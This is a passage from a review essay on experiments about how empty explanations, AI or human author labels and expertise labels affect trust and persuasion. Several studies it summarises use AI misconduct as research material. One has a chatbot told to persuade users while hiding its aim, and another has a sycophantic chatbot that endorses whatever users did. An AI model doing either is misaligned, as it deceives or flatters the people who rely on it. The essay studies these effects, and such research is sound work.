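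Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, ran what they believed was the first test of this. They had in mind Adrian Weller's worry that companies might use empty explanations to soothe users. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for an imagined mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app always recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten were told how the app supposedly used the mother's details and how certain it was.

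Nobody in the first group chose the salad, while four people in each of the other two groups did. The first, second and third groups gave median answers of 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale when asked whether they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations. Eiband and colleagues did not test these results for statistical significance, because the groups were so small. Fisher's test on the salad choices of the first two groups, none of ten against four of ten, gives a p-value of about .09.

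The placebic version of this app also contained more than the copier's "because". One of its messages told users that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation since it was calculated by the algorithm". This included a promise about the outcome, although the reason given for it was empty. The four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, and three of those who did not choose it said they knew the algorithm promised a better result with it. They seem to have weighed the promise against her tastes, as they might any other claim.

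*Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, by Ooge, Kato and Verbert, tested a reason that more clearly carried no information. Wiski, a learning platform, recommended mathematics exercises to 37 adolescents. It told a third of them that each exercise "is recommended because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". Another third saw a real explanation, with an estimate of how many attempts they would need and a chart of how many their peers had needed. The rest saw only the recommendation.

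The placebo explanation made no significant difference to any measure of trust, and the group that saw it had the lowest median ratings of the platform's competence and integrity. Real explanations raised a combined trust score compared with either of the other versions, but they didn't raise ratings on a direct question about trust. With 12 or 13 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects larger than one standard deviation. It is therefore only weak evidence against the nutrition study, whose own evidence is also weak.

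Both groups of researchers recommend that future experiments include a placebic explanation as a baseline. If people trust a system more when it gives an explanation, the cause could be the information in the explanation or the mere presence of one. Comparing a real explanation with a placebic one isolates the effect of the information. The fixed-content experiment compares a placebic explanation with none, which isolates the effect of an explanation being present.

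In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) ran both comparisons on a larger scale. They asked 189 people to choose the age at which imaginary Americans should claim their Social Security pensions. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best age after each one. A third of the participants saw nothing more, a third also saw a placebic explanation from an "AI agent", and a third saw what the researchers call an actionable explanation. For a person who should file at 70, the placebic text was "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The actionable text was that the person had a long lifespan, so should file later to increase the monthly payments. All participants then did ten test cases without any help.

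In the test, people who had seen actionable explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for those who had seen placebic ones and 2.87 for those who had seen none. Only the actionable group clearly learned something from the explanations. An equivalence test with bounds of half a year either way supported the view that placebic explanations made no difference to performance. Those bounds are generous, because actionable explanations beat placebic ones by 0.53 years, and two groups that differed by nearly that much could still have counted as equivalent.

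Users were equally satisfied with the agent for both kinds of explanation, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Shymanski and colleagues take this as a warning against judging explanations by asking users whether they like them. It is a good warning, since these users were just as happy with explanations that taught them nothing. The researchers had also predicted that placebic explanations would satisfy people more than none, but people who saw them were no more satisfied with their practice than people who saw no explanations (p = .61). The group without explanations had no agent to rate, so the study did not test whether merely having an explanation affects satisfaction with the agent.

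Earlier studies that Shymanski and colleagues review are just as mixed. Pias and colleagues found that placebic explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier compared with no explanation. Bingjie Liu found that they raised trust when people believed a human had made the decision, but not when people believed a machine had. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that placebic explanations for removing online comments made human moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. If this difference between humans and machines is real, it would fit the idea that an empty reason works partly as a courtesy, since we may give a person credit for bothering to explain but not a program.

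Professionals who know the task well have less need for explanations. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) showed 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers, a shift plan with six changes proposed by an AI system. Each person judged one set of proposals with explanations and one without. The explanations were a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing". An experienced planner could probably have worked them out from the plan itself, though they did carry some information.

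People looked more at the advice when it came with explanations. The median share of viewing time spent on that part of the screen rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. The average number of proposals accepted barely changed, from 4.44 out of six to 4.50. Some of the shift in gaze occurred because there was more text to read. The fall in attention to the plan is a possible concern, because the plan is where a manager would find out that a proposal was bad. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check by eye. Whether that is an improvement depends on how good the proposals were, which the average number accepted doesn't measure. With 16 people, the experiment had 80% power only to detect a change in acceptance of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

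### Explanations for right and wrong answers

Chatbots rarely give empty explanations. They usually answer a factual question with a paragraph of dates, figures and causes, some of which may be false. Unlike an empty explanation, a substantive but false one gives the reader grounds for the conclusion. Someone who reads a false claim that a country has 300 million people, and therefore concludes that it has more than its neighbour, has still responded to a reason.

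Comparing an answer with and without such an explanation does not hold content fixed, because the explanation adds content. If researchers include both right and wrong answers, they can still use the comparison to test whether explanations help people tell the two apart or only make people more or less likely to accept any answer.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) did this with 308 people and an imaginary chatbot called Theta. They picked 12 factual questions that had two possible answers and that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they had ChatGPT write one paragraph supporting the right answer and one supporting the wrong answer. Participants saw Theta answer eight of the questions, four correctly and four incorrectly, with or without the supporting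 paragraph and with or without links to sources.

Without sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. (Wrong answers started higher because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions on which intuition misleads.) The gain was larger for right answers, but they report no significant difference between the two gains. People's ratings are clearer evidence that they could hardly tell the explanations apart. They gave the justification an average of 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Fewer people also wrote a follow-up question when they were given an explanation. For right answers, the share fell from 71.4% to 28.2%.

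Links to sources, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2% when shown on their own. Links let readers check an answer, although 189 of the 308 never clicked on one. Kim and colleagues made sure that the sources were real and relevant. Links to pages that did not exist, or that did not support the answer, might well reassure people who never click without helping anyone else.

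Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation on harder material. They showed high-school graduates an AI system's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants could follow the problems but mostly could not solve them. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw one kind of explanation: the model's reasoning trace (the text a reasoning model generates before its answer), a summary of that trace, an explanation written afterwards in favour of the answer, or arguments for and against it.

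The last column below gives the sensitivity calculated from the acceptance rates. Zero means that people could not tell right answers from wrong ones at all.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
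| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations, which argue only for the AI's answer, make people more likely to accept that answer whether or not it is correct. Their figures support only part of this. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points but did not change acceptance of wrong ones. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, but a difference between two percentages has a standard error of around 7 points because each is based on only about 100 judgements. They also say that both traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. In their results, this share was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation.

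The case for showing both sides holds up better. People shown both sides accepted wrong answers least often, and they accepted right answers more often than people who saw no explanation. The trace did about as well on sensitivity, but it did so by making people more willing to accept answers in general as well as somewhat better at judging which to accept. Where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, showing the arguments for and against would be the better choice. The samples are too small for much confidence in the ranking.

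Explanations can also seem to improve people's decisions without helping them spot errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some people also saw what the system had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, and some saw explanations in ordinary language. The researchers chose cars for which the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two separate conclusions agreed, so agreement carried no information about whether to follow the advice.

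People treated it as informative anyway. They followed the advice more, whether it was right or wrong, when they could see that the two assessments agreed, but seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. Separately, explanations made people more accurate, but Mishra and colleagues attribute this to people following the advice more in general. When advice is right three times out of four, following it more often produces better decisions on average, even for someone who can't tell when it is wrong. With a worse system, the same explanations would have produced worse decisions.

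The visible agreement in this experiment resembles a placebic reason because it looked like support for the advice but, for these cars, was not. The people who relied on it were applying a sensible rule, so it would be harsh to call them mindless. Two assessments based on different evidence usually are more trustworthy when they agree, and nobody had told the participants that the researchers had removed this connection. Their failure to become more cautious when the assessments conflicted is harder to defend, since the same rule implies that they should have.

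None of these three experiments included an empty explanation, so they can't separate the persuasive effect of an explanation's content from that of its presence. An experiment could separate them by attaching no explanation, an empty one or a full one to both right and wrong answers. If the empty explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers as much as the full one did, the presence of an explanation would be responsible. If only the full one did, the cause would be persuasive falsehoods in the explanation, and shorter or plainer explanations would help only by leaving some of them out.

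### When a poor explanation lowers trust

A poor explanation can also make people underrate a system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier that highlighted the parts of a picture behind each decision. When the highlights made little sense to a human, people significantly underestimated the system's accuracy, even though they had watched it perform. Such highlights can be informative, since a program that identifies a dog correctly while highlighting the grass might well fail on a dog indoors. But people's estimates followed the quality of the explanations independently of the accuracy they observed.

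The chatbot study by Kim and colleagues is a similar case with written explanations. Three of its 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes the share roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent and 83.3% when they were consistent. ChatGPT had produced the contradictions unprompted, and Kim and colleagues did not assign them at random, so the three questions may have differed from the other nine in some other way. Even so, several participants described the mismatch in the Brazil answer, and one worked out the percentage.

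People who noticed such a contradiction must have been responding to more than the presence of an explanation. Most people still accepted the inconsistent answers. They may have skimmed the figures, or they may have seen the problem but had no better guess, and we can't tell which from the rate of agreement. Asking people afterwards what the explanation had said would help to tell, and it would have been useful to ask the people at the copier too.

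## Labels that name AI or a human as the author

Lawmakers have taken up source labels, hoping people will think harder about a text or a chatbot's claims once they know an AI produced them.

### Labels on written arguments

In June 2024, Gallegos and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write one message for each of four policy proposals, on student-athletes' pay, drug imports, geoengineering and the liability of social media platforms. They corrected factual errors by hand and changed nothing else. Each of 1,601 Americans then read one message, credited to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

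The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Readers who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96) and 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was, how confident they felt in their opinion, or whether they would share the message.

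Gallegos and colleagues did not run an equivalence test. Their study was designed to detect a difference of 3 points, and the 90% intervals calculated from their figures lie within 3 points of zero for both differences. These intervals are still consistent with an AI label removing a little under a fifth of the persuasive effect compared with no label.

Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so the result isn't due to people ignoring or disbelieving the labels. Readers who saw no label were divided, with 39% thinking a human had written the message, 31% thinking an AI had, and the rest unsure. The labels therefore changed many people's beliefs about the author but had little effect on how much the arguments changed their opinions.

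Gallegos and colleagues suggest that the style of the messages may explain this. GPT-4o's arguments relied on evidence and logic, which readers can find convincing whoever wrote them. An AI label might weaken a message about personal experience much more, because the reader would learn that nobody had had the experience. Four messages are also too few to represent AI-written arguments in general, and all four concerned issues on which people had weak opinions.

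The AI label showed hints of a penalty compared with the human label. Older readers responded worse to the AI label by an estimated 3.13 points (−5.80 to −0.46), though age was one of five characteristics the researchers examined. Among people who believed their label, the AI label's disadvantage was 1.82 points (−3.74 to 0.10), compared with 1.04 among all participants. The comparison among believers is less reliable than the main one because more people disbelieved the human label than the AI label, so the analysis dropped more people from the human-label group.

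### Labels on a conversation

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment tested an AI label in conversation, where a label could matter more because people respond to whoever they think is on the other side. The equivalence test described earlier showed that the label had at most a small effect on persuasion. The average shift was 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it, before adjusting for differences between policy issues. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found the conversation.

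People could hardly have missed this label, which appeared on a card before the chat and in a banner throughout, but it told them little they did not already know. When asked afterwards who they had talked with, 98–99% of people in every group said an AI chatbot, including those who had seen no label. This explanation would not work for the written messages, because readers could not guess who had written them.

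To test whether it matters that people think they are talking to a machine, researchers have to persuade some participants that they are talking to a human. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) did this with 955 people who held either a conspiracy belief or some other belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o argued against the belief for two rounds. The researchers introduced it as either an AI or an "expert", and also varied whether it wrote in a neutral or a humanlike style.

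Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy beliefs and 5 for the others. Neither the introduction nor the style made a significant difference. Of the people told they were talking with an expert, 45% later described their partner in terms that clearly implied a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

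Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of no effect. A Bayes factor compares how well two models predict the data. Theirs compared a simple model with one that had six extra terms, for the introduction, the style and all their interactions. The result is a strong reason to drop the six terms as a set, but it doesn't show how large an effect the introduction alone could still have, as an equivalence test would have.

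Less than a year later, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reported a different result on a narrower topic. People with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine debated a conspiracy theory about the disease with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Some knew it was an AI, while others believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points with the AI label and by about 13 with a human one, a gap of 5.88 points (2.58 to 9.17). Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite because they expected people to feel less defensive with a machine, but participants rated the AI as less neutral and more threatening to their freedom.

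The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving about 182. They had no reason to exclude anyone from the AI-label group for such doubts, so the two groups were no longer comparable. If the 87 doubters had changed their minds as much as the AI-label group did, including them would reduce the gap to about 4 points. If they had not changed their minds at all, the gap would be about 1.7 points, too small for a study of this size to distinguish from zero.

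The human label also came with artificial delays and a backstory that made the supposed person fairly sympathetic, and either could have added to the label's effect. Ballot and colleagues suggest that they probably found a difference where Boissin and colleagues did not because of the topic and growing wariness of AI. The two experiments also used different models and human identities, so settling which explanation is right would take a single experiment with several topics.

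### Telling people what a chatbot is for

Knowing that a speaker is a machine does little to help people decide whether to trust its arguments. Its instructions are more informative, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave their third group both the AI label and the chatbot's actual instructions. These included the position it would defend, its method of persuading with facts, and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade.

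Support rose by only 6.3 points in this group, which was 6.83 points (4.40 to 9.26) less than in the group that saw the AI label alone. People also reported arguing back more in their minds, and rated the conversation as more manipulative and the chatbot as about 5 points colder, though they were not significantly angrier. These measures came after the final rating of the policy, so they can't establish that arguing back caused the smaller rise in support.

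The disclosure reduced persuasion in both the more and the less persuadable halves of the 60 policy issues, which suggests that the finding generalises. The estimated reduction was also in the same direction for every issue, but this is weaker evidence because the statistical method pulls the estimate for each issue towards the overall average.

It could be quite reasonable for people who had seen the instructions to respond half as much. Someone who learns that a speaker is arguing for one side can infer that it will leave out whatever helps the other, even though the facts it does present are no less true. The order to conceal its purpose is another reason to distrust it.

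The disclosure revealed the chatbot's purpose, its method and its order to conceal that purpose, and the experiment can't separate their effects. This matters for policy because a campaign that openly stated its purpose would have no such order to reveal, so its disclosure could well have a smaller effect than the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured. People in the experiment also had to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot, whereas someone who saw such a notice in ordinary life could close the window.

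Information about a model's politics seems to have a similar effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people in its stronger treatment group rated the model as 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive and were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. Their trust in AI chatbots in general fell by only 0.10.

A warning about a model's habits had less effect than the disclosure of purpose. In Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters and agrees with users even when they are wrong. The researchers had instructed it to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified. Some people saw no banner above the chat, and others saw one of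 three:

- a statement that the chatbot was an AI
- that statement with a warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong
- the same warning with a further sentence about harm to relationships and well-being

The plain AI statement had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. The two warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their ratings of its objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither warning significantly changed how strongly people believed they had been in the right, or whether they meant to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

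Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic AI without reducing its influence, but their evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. They decided in advance that a reduction of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter, and that they would conclude a warning did not work only if the 95% interval excluded a reduction of that size. They tested two warnings on two outcomes, and three of the four intervals include reductions larger than 0.15.

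The estimates are also close together. The warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was significant, and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, which was not. A direct comparison of those effects would probably find no difference. The warnings may well have weakened the chatbot's influence slightly, by about as much as they changed some of the ratings. Either way, they did far less than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure, perhaps because people find it harder to discount a judgement they want to be true. Users warned that the chatbot "may" agree too readily can also still believe that it agrees with them because they are right.

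### Why ratings of a source can change by themselves

Many experiments find that an AI label lowers people's opinion of a message or its author. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) found in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* that the label lowered ratings of accuracy but had only limited effects on anything else. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which public health messages lost credibility when they disclosed from the start that an AI had written them.

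Such results are compatible with labels having almost no effect on attitudes, because a fall in trust may only slightly change what someone thinks of a policy. As an invented example, suppose that a label lowers trust in the author by 0.15 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of lost trust reduces the effect of the same arguments by 2 points on a 100-point scale. The label then reduces persuasion by 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 points. With a standard deviation of 25 points and no measure of earlier opinions, detecting that would take more than 100,000 people per group. Any small effect on trust will similarly have little effect on attitudes unless attitudes depend heavily on trust.

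Trust should matter most when readers have little other information, as with an unsupported claim about a drug's side effects. People asked whether a source is trustworthy will also naturally think of the label, and may answer with their general opinion of AI. They have no particular reason to think of the label when asked whether colleges should pay athletes.

A label can greatly change how people think a text was produced but barely change their opinion of it. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, asked people to read one of two short stories, both by Claude, and analysed the answers of the 254 who remembered the author line and passed a check on the story. Those who believed the author was an American fiction writer estimated that the story had taken 148 minutes to write, compared with 6 minutes for those who believed it was an AI. Yet the story's average rating, on a scale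 from 1 to 7, was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label, and none of these differences was significant.

The sample was too small to rule out a modest penalty. The average effect was near zero, but it differed between readers. People with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story if they thought an AI had written it, while people with a high opinion of AI showed no such preference.

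Labels can affect memory as well as ratings. In *The disclosure dilemma*, people who knew from the start that an AI had written the health messages also remembered 17% less of the information in them. They may have paid less attention because they had a lower opinion of the source. If so, the label made the messages less useful to people who could have learned from them. Hiding the AI's role was also risky, because people who discovered it afterwards trusted the source much less.

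The effect of an AI label depends on what people believe about the other texts they see. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and attributed them to either a human or an AI. The AI label lowered trust only when people believed the set mixed human and AI profiles, which Jakesch and colleagues named the replicant effect. Perhaps people who think every host uses AI don't hold it against any one of them, whereas in a mixed set, using AI seems to reveal something about the host.

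Labelling some posts can also affect how readers judge the rest. Mitrevska and colleagues cite evidence that when only some posts carry a credibility warning, readers find the others more believable, even after researchers have explained how the labelling works. If AI labels have the same effect, part of the gap between labelled and unlabelled posts in a mixed feed comes from readers finding the unlabelled ones more believable. Experiments that show each person a single text, as Gallegos and colleagues' did, could not detect this effect.

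### Labels on bad arguments and false claims

All the persuasion experiments above used competent arguments. A label might matter more for a bad argument, where readers need a reason to look closely. In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) gave 505 Americans a short introduction to logical fallacies, then asked them to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Each person saw either one author label on every comment or no labels. Whatever the label, humans had written all the comments with help from an AI.

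People rated the sound comments about the same whatever the label, at 3.84 on average. The fallacious comments were another matter:

| Label on the comments | Logic of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |

The human labels lowered people's sensitivity. The gap between their ratings of sound and fallacious comments was about 1.4 points with no label and 0.5 when the label named a human. As in the persuasion experiments, the AI label made little difference compared with no label. The same labels had little effect on how three language models rated the comments.

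Nahar and colleagues think that people relaxed when they believed a human had written the comments, and report that those groups finished in about 25 minutes, compared with 28 for the others. Petty and Cacioppo's theory would predict that less scrutiny makes weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so. The strong arguments did no worse here, but a general liking for human authors could have offset the loss. People might also read a human's comment more charitably and supply the missing premise.

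A replication would be useful before relying on this result. The difference of nearly a full point on a five-point scale is much larger than other label experiments have found. It is also odd that people treated unlabelled comments like those labelled as AI, since most people assume that a comment under a news article comes from a person. The ratings covered only the quality of the logic. A reader could overlook a fallacy without adopting the commenter's opinion, and the experiment did not measure whether opinions on the issue changed.

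AI labels seem to have made people worse at judging the accuracy of science posts in a Chinese experiment. *Visible sources and invisible risks* (March 2026) reports on 433 people who read eight posts about food and health, four accurate and four false, in the style of the social network Weibo. Randomly chosen posts carried a red notice saying that a detector had identified the content as AI-generated. The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones.

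The paper attributes this result to people seeing AI as objective, which lends authority to false claims, and also as cold, which counts against a good explanation. A simpler possibility is that the notice only made readers less sure of their own judgement. Their ratings would then move towards the middle of the scale, falling for accurate posts, which people in a pretest had rated above 3.5, and rising for false ones, which they had rated between 1.5 and 2.5. Asking people how confident they were in each rating would help to distinguish the two accounts. The experiment took place in 2024 and used only eight posts, so its result may not hold for other posts, other countries or people who have since grown used to such notices.

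### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr summarise it, companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Article 50 does not prescribe a design. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-generated content may not change its persuasiveness* notes that the Act also requires organisations to label the AI-generated or manipulated content they deploy, and that two 2023 US bills with similar rules did not pass.

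Gallegos and colleagues point out that judging such a rule by its effect on persuasion means comparing an AI label with no label, because human authors would not have to label their work. That difference was close to zero in their experiment and in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's. The larger effects came from false claims that a human was the author, which the rule may help to prevent. People may also want to know whether they are talking to a machine, and a label can give them that information even if it doesn't change their minds.

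Rauchfleisch and Jungherr look to the EU's regulation on political advertising for a rule that would weaken persuasion. The regulation requires advertisements to name their sponsors and, if they use personal data to choose an audience, to explain how. It does not cover chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that Article 50 also require disclosure of a chatbot's purpose and instructions, and that this disclosure be binding and open to audit, since an operator could otherwise misstate the purpose.

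Disclosure would also hurt honest persuaders. People who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. A health ministry that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might therefore lose influence and goodwill that a campaign lying about its purpose would keep unless somebody checked.

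## Labels that claim expertise

A source label can indicate the author's expertise, as well as whether the author is a human or an AI. Psychologists were attaching expertise labels to identical texts more than seventy years before researchers asked people to judge advice from an "AI nurse".

### Trusted and distrusted authors

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students a booklet of four articles, each with the name of its supposed source at the end. They wrote two articles on each topic, one for each side, using much the same facts, and credited each article either to a source that most students trusted or to one that few did. For instance, an article on whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine was credited to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of students rated as trustworthy,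 or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% did.

Students gave their opinions five days before reading, in what they believed was an unrelated national survey, then again just after reading and four weeks later. The main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions. The table shows the share of cases in which stated opinion moved towards the article just after reading, minus the share in which it moved away.

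| Topic | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Selling antihistamines without a prescription | 22.6% | 13.3% |
| Atomic submarines | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| Blame for a steel shortage | 22.9% | −3.8% |
| Television and the closure of cinemas | 12.9% | 16.7% |
| All topics | 23.0% | 6.6% |

Hovland and Weiss report the overall gap of 16.4 points as significant (p < .01), but it varied greatly between topics. Treating the four topics as a sample from a wider population gives a p-value of about .15, so the experiment is much better evidence about these articles than about articles in general. The exception, cinemas, is easy to explain after the fact, because the distrusted source was a film gossip columnist, who might well know as much about cinemas as *Fortune* magazine, the trusted source.

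Students learned about the same amount whether or not they trusted the source, answering 84.0% of factual questions correctly when they did and 81.5% when they did not. But among students who already agreed with an article, 72% thought its facts justified its conclusion when they trusted the source, compared with 51% when they distrusted it.

Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Net opinion change had fallen to 12.3% for trusted sources and risen to 14.0% for distrusted ones. Psychologists call this delayed rise the *sleeper effect*. Hovland and Weiss suggest that students still remembered some of the content but no longer thought of its source when giving their opinion. This doesn't require them to have forgotten the source, and more than half could still name it when asked. If this explanation is right, an experiment that measures opinions immediately after reading could greatly overstate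 how long a label matters.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of expertise, because the labels varied both knowledge and motive. *Pravda*'s writers may have known plenty about submarines, but students had reason to doubt their honesty. The experiment also had no unlabelled article, so it cannot show whether the trusted names increased persuasion, the distrusted ones reduced it, or both.

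### When expertise mattered

Petty and colleagues varied expertise more directly. They played 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri a recorded argument that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating. They told half of the students that it was based on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, and the other half that it was based on a report by a class at a local high school.

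The strong version of the message relied on statistics, such as a recovery in test scores at universities that had introduced the exam. The weak version relied on opinion and anecdote, such as a story about a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. To vary personal relevance, the researchers told some students that any change would take effect the next year and others that it would take effect in ten years, long after they had left.

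The outcome was again a stated attitude. The figures below are standardised scores, on which students who heard no message averaged −0.18.

| When the exam would start, and arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year, strong | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Next year, weak | −0.38 | −0.58 | 0.20 |
| In ten years, strong | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.52 |
| In ten years, weak | 0.25 | −0.64 | 0.89 |

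Expertise had an average effect of about 0.7 standard deviations when the exam was ten years away and 0.1 when it was a year away. The effect of argument quality was about 0.3 for the distant exam and 1.1 for the near one. The elaboration likelihood model predicts this pattern, although the interaction between expertise and the exam's timing only just reached significance (F = 3.92, where 3.91 was needed).

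Part of the gap between the expert and high-school labels may have come from the high-school label making the arguments less persuasive, rather than the expert label making them more so. Students with little at stake who heard weak arguments attributed to a high-school class were less favourable to the exam than students who heard no arguments, though the difference was not significant. An AI company would be choosing between an expert label and no label, and this experiment did not compare those.

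Students also judged the author's expertise from the arguments themselves. On a scale from 1 to 11, they rated the Carnegie Commission's author 6.8 for how qualified they were and the high-school author 5.7. The difference was much larger between strong arguments, whose author they rated 7.6, and weak ones, whose author they rated 4.9. An expert label may therefore add little for a close reader, because the text already gives them a good idea of whether the author knows the subject.

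### Doctors and AI on the same advice

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, used a doctor as the expert. They showed people four short exchanges, each with a patient's question and an answer, about a colonoscopy, agoraphobia, acid reflux and giving up smoking. ChatGPT had drafted every answer and a doctor had edited it. The label attributed the answers to a doctor, an AI chatbot, or an AI chatbot with revisions by a doctor.

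In the first study, with 1,050 people, those who saw the doctor label rated the advice as more reliable than those who saw the AI label, by 0.28 standard deviations. The gap between the doctor label and a label crediting both a doctor and AI was almost the same (0.29). People also found advice labeled as a doctor's more empathetic, but no easier to understand. A second study, with 1,230 people in the UK, found the same pattern and also asked how willing people were to follow the advice. They were less willing under both labels that mentioned AI than under the doctor label, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

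These outcomes are all ratings or stated intentions. The only action measured was at the end of the second study, when participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. They did not know the link was fictitious. The share who saved it was 19.3% with the doctor label, 18.5% with the AI label and 22.9% with the combined label. Neither the AI label nor the combined label differed significantly from the doctor label.

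The 95% interval for the difference in link-saving between the doctor and AI labels runs from roughly −6 to +5 percentage points. If the AI label had reduced link-saving as strongly as it lowered stated willingness, only about 12% of people would have saved the link, a fall of 7 points. So the label probably affected link-saving less than the ratings. But saving a link differs from following advice, and someone who distrusts a medical chatbot may still be curious to try it.

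A doctor's involvement did not restore the ratings of AI advice, and using AI can also lower people's opinions of doctors. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, and were less willing to book an appointment, if the doctor's description mentioned using AI, even for administration. Willingness to book was again a stated intention, and the participants had no advice to judge.

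Randomising the label matters because it lets researchers test whether the label itself changes people's ratings. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians guessed who had written pieces of psychological advice and did about as well as chance. They gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. Believing this may have improved their opinion of the advice, but they may equally have guessed "expert" because they thought the advice was good.

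### Why "expert AI" against "human expert" cannot measure expertise

A label such as "human doctor" or "expert AI model" describes both the kind of author and the author's expertise. Suppose that people's average agreement with a fixed text is

agreement = b + a (if the label names an AI) + e (if it claims expertise) + i (if it does both)

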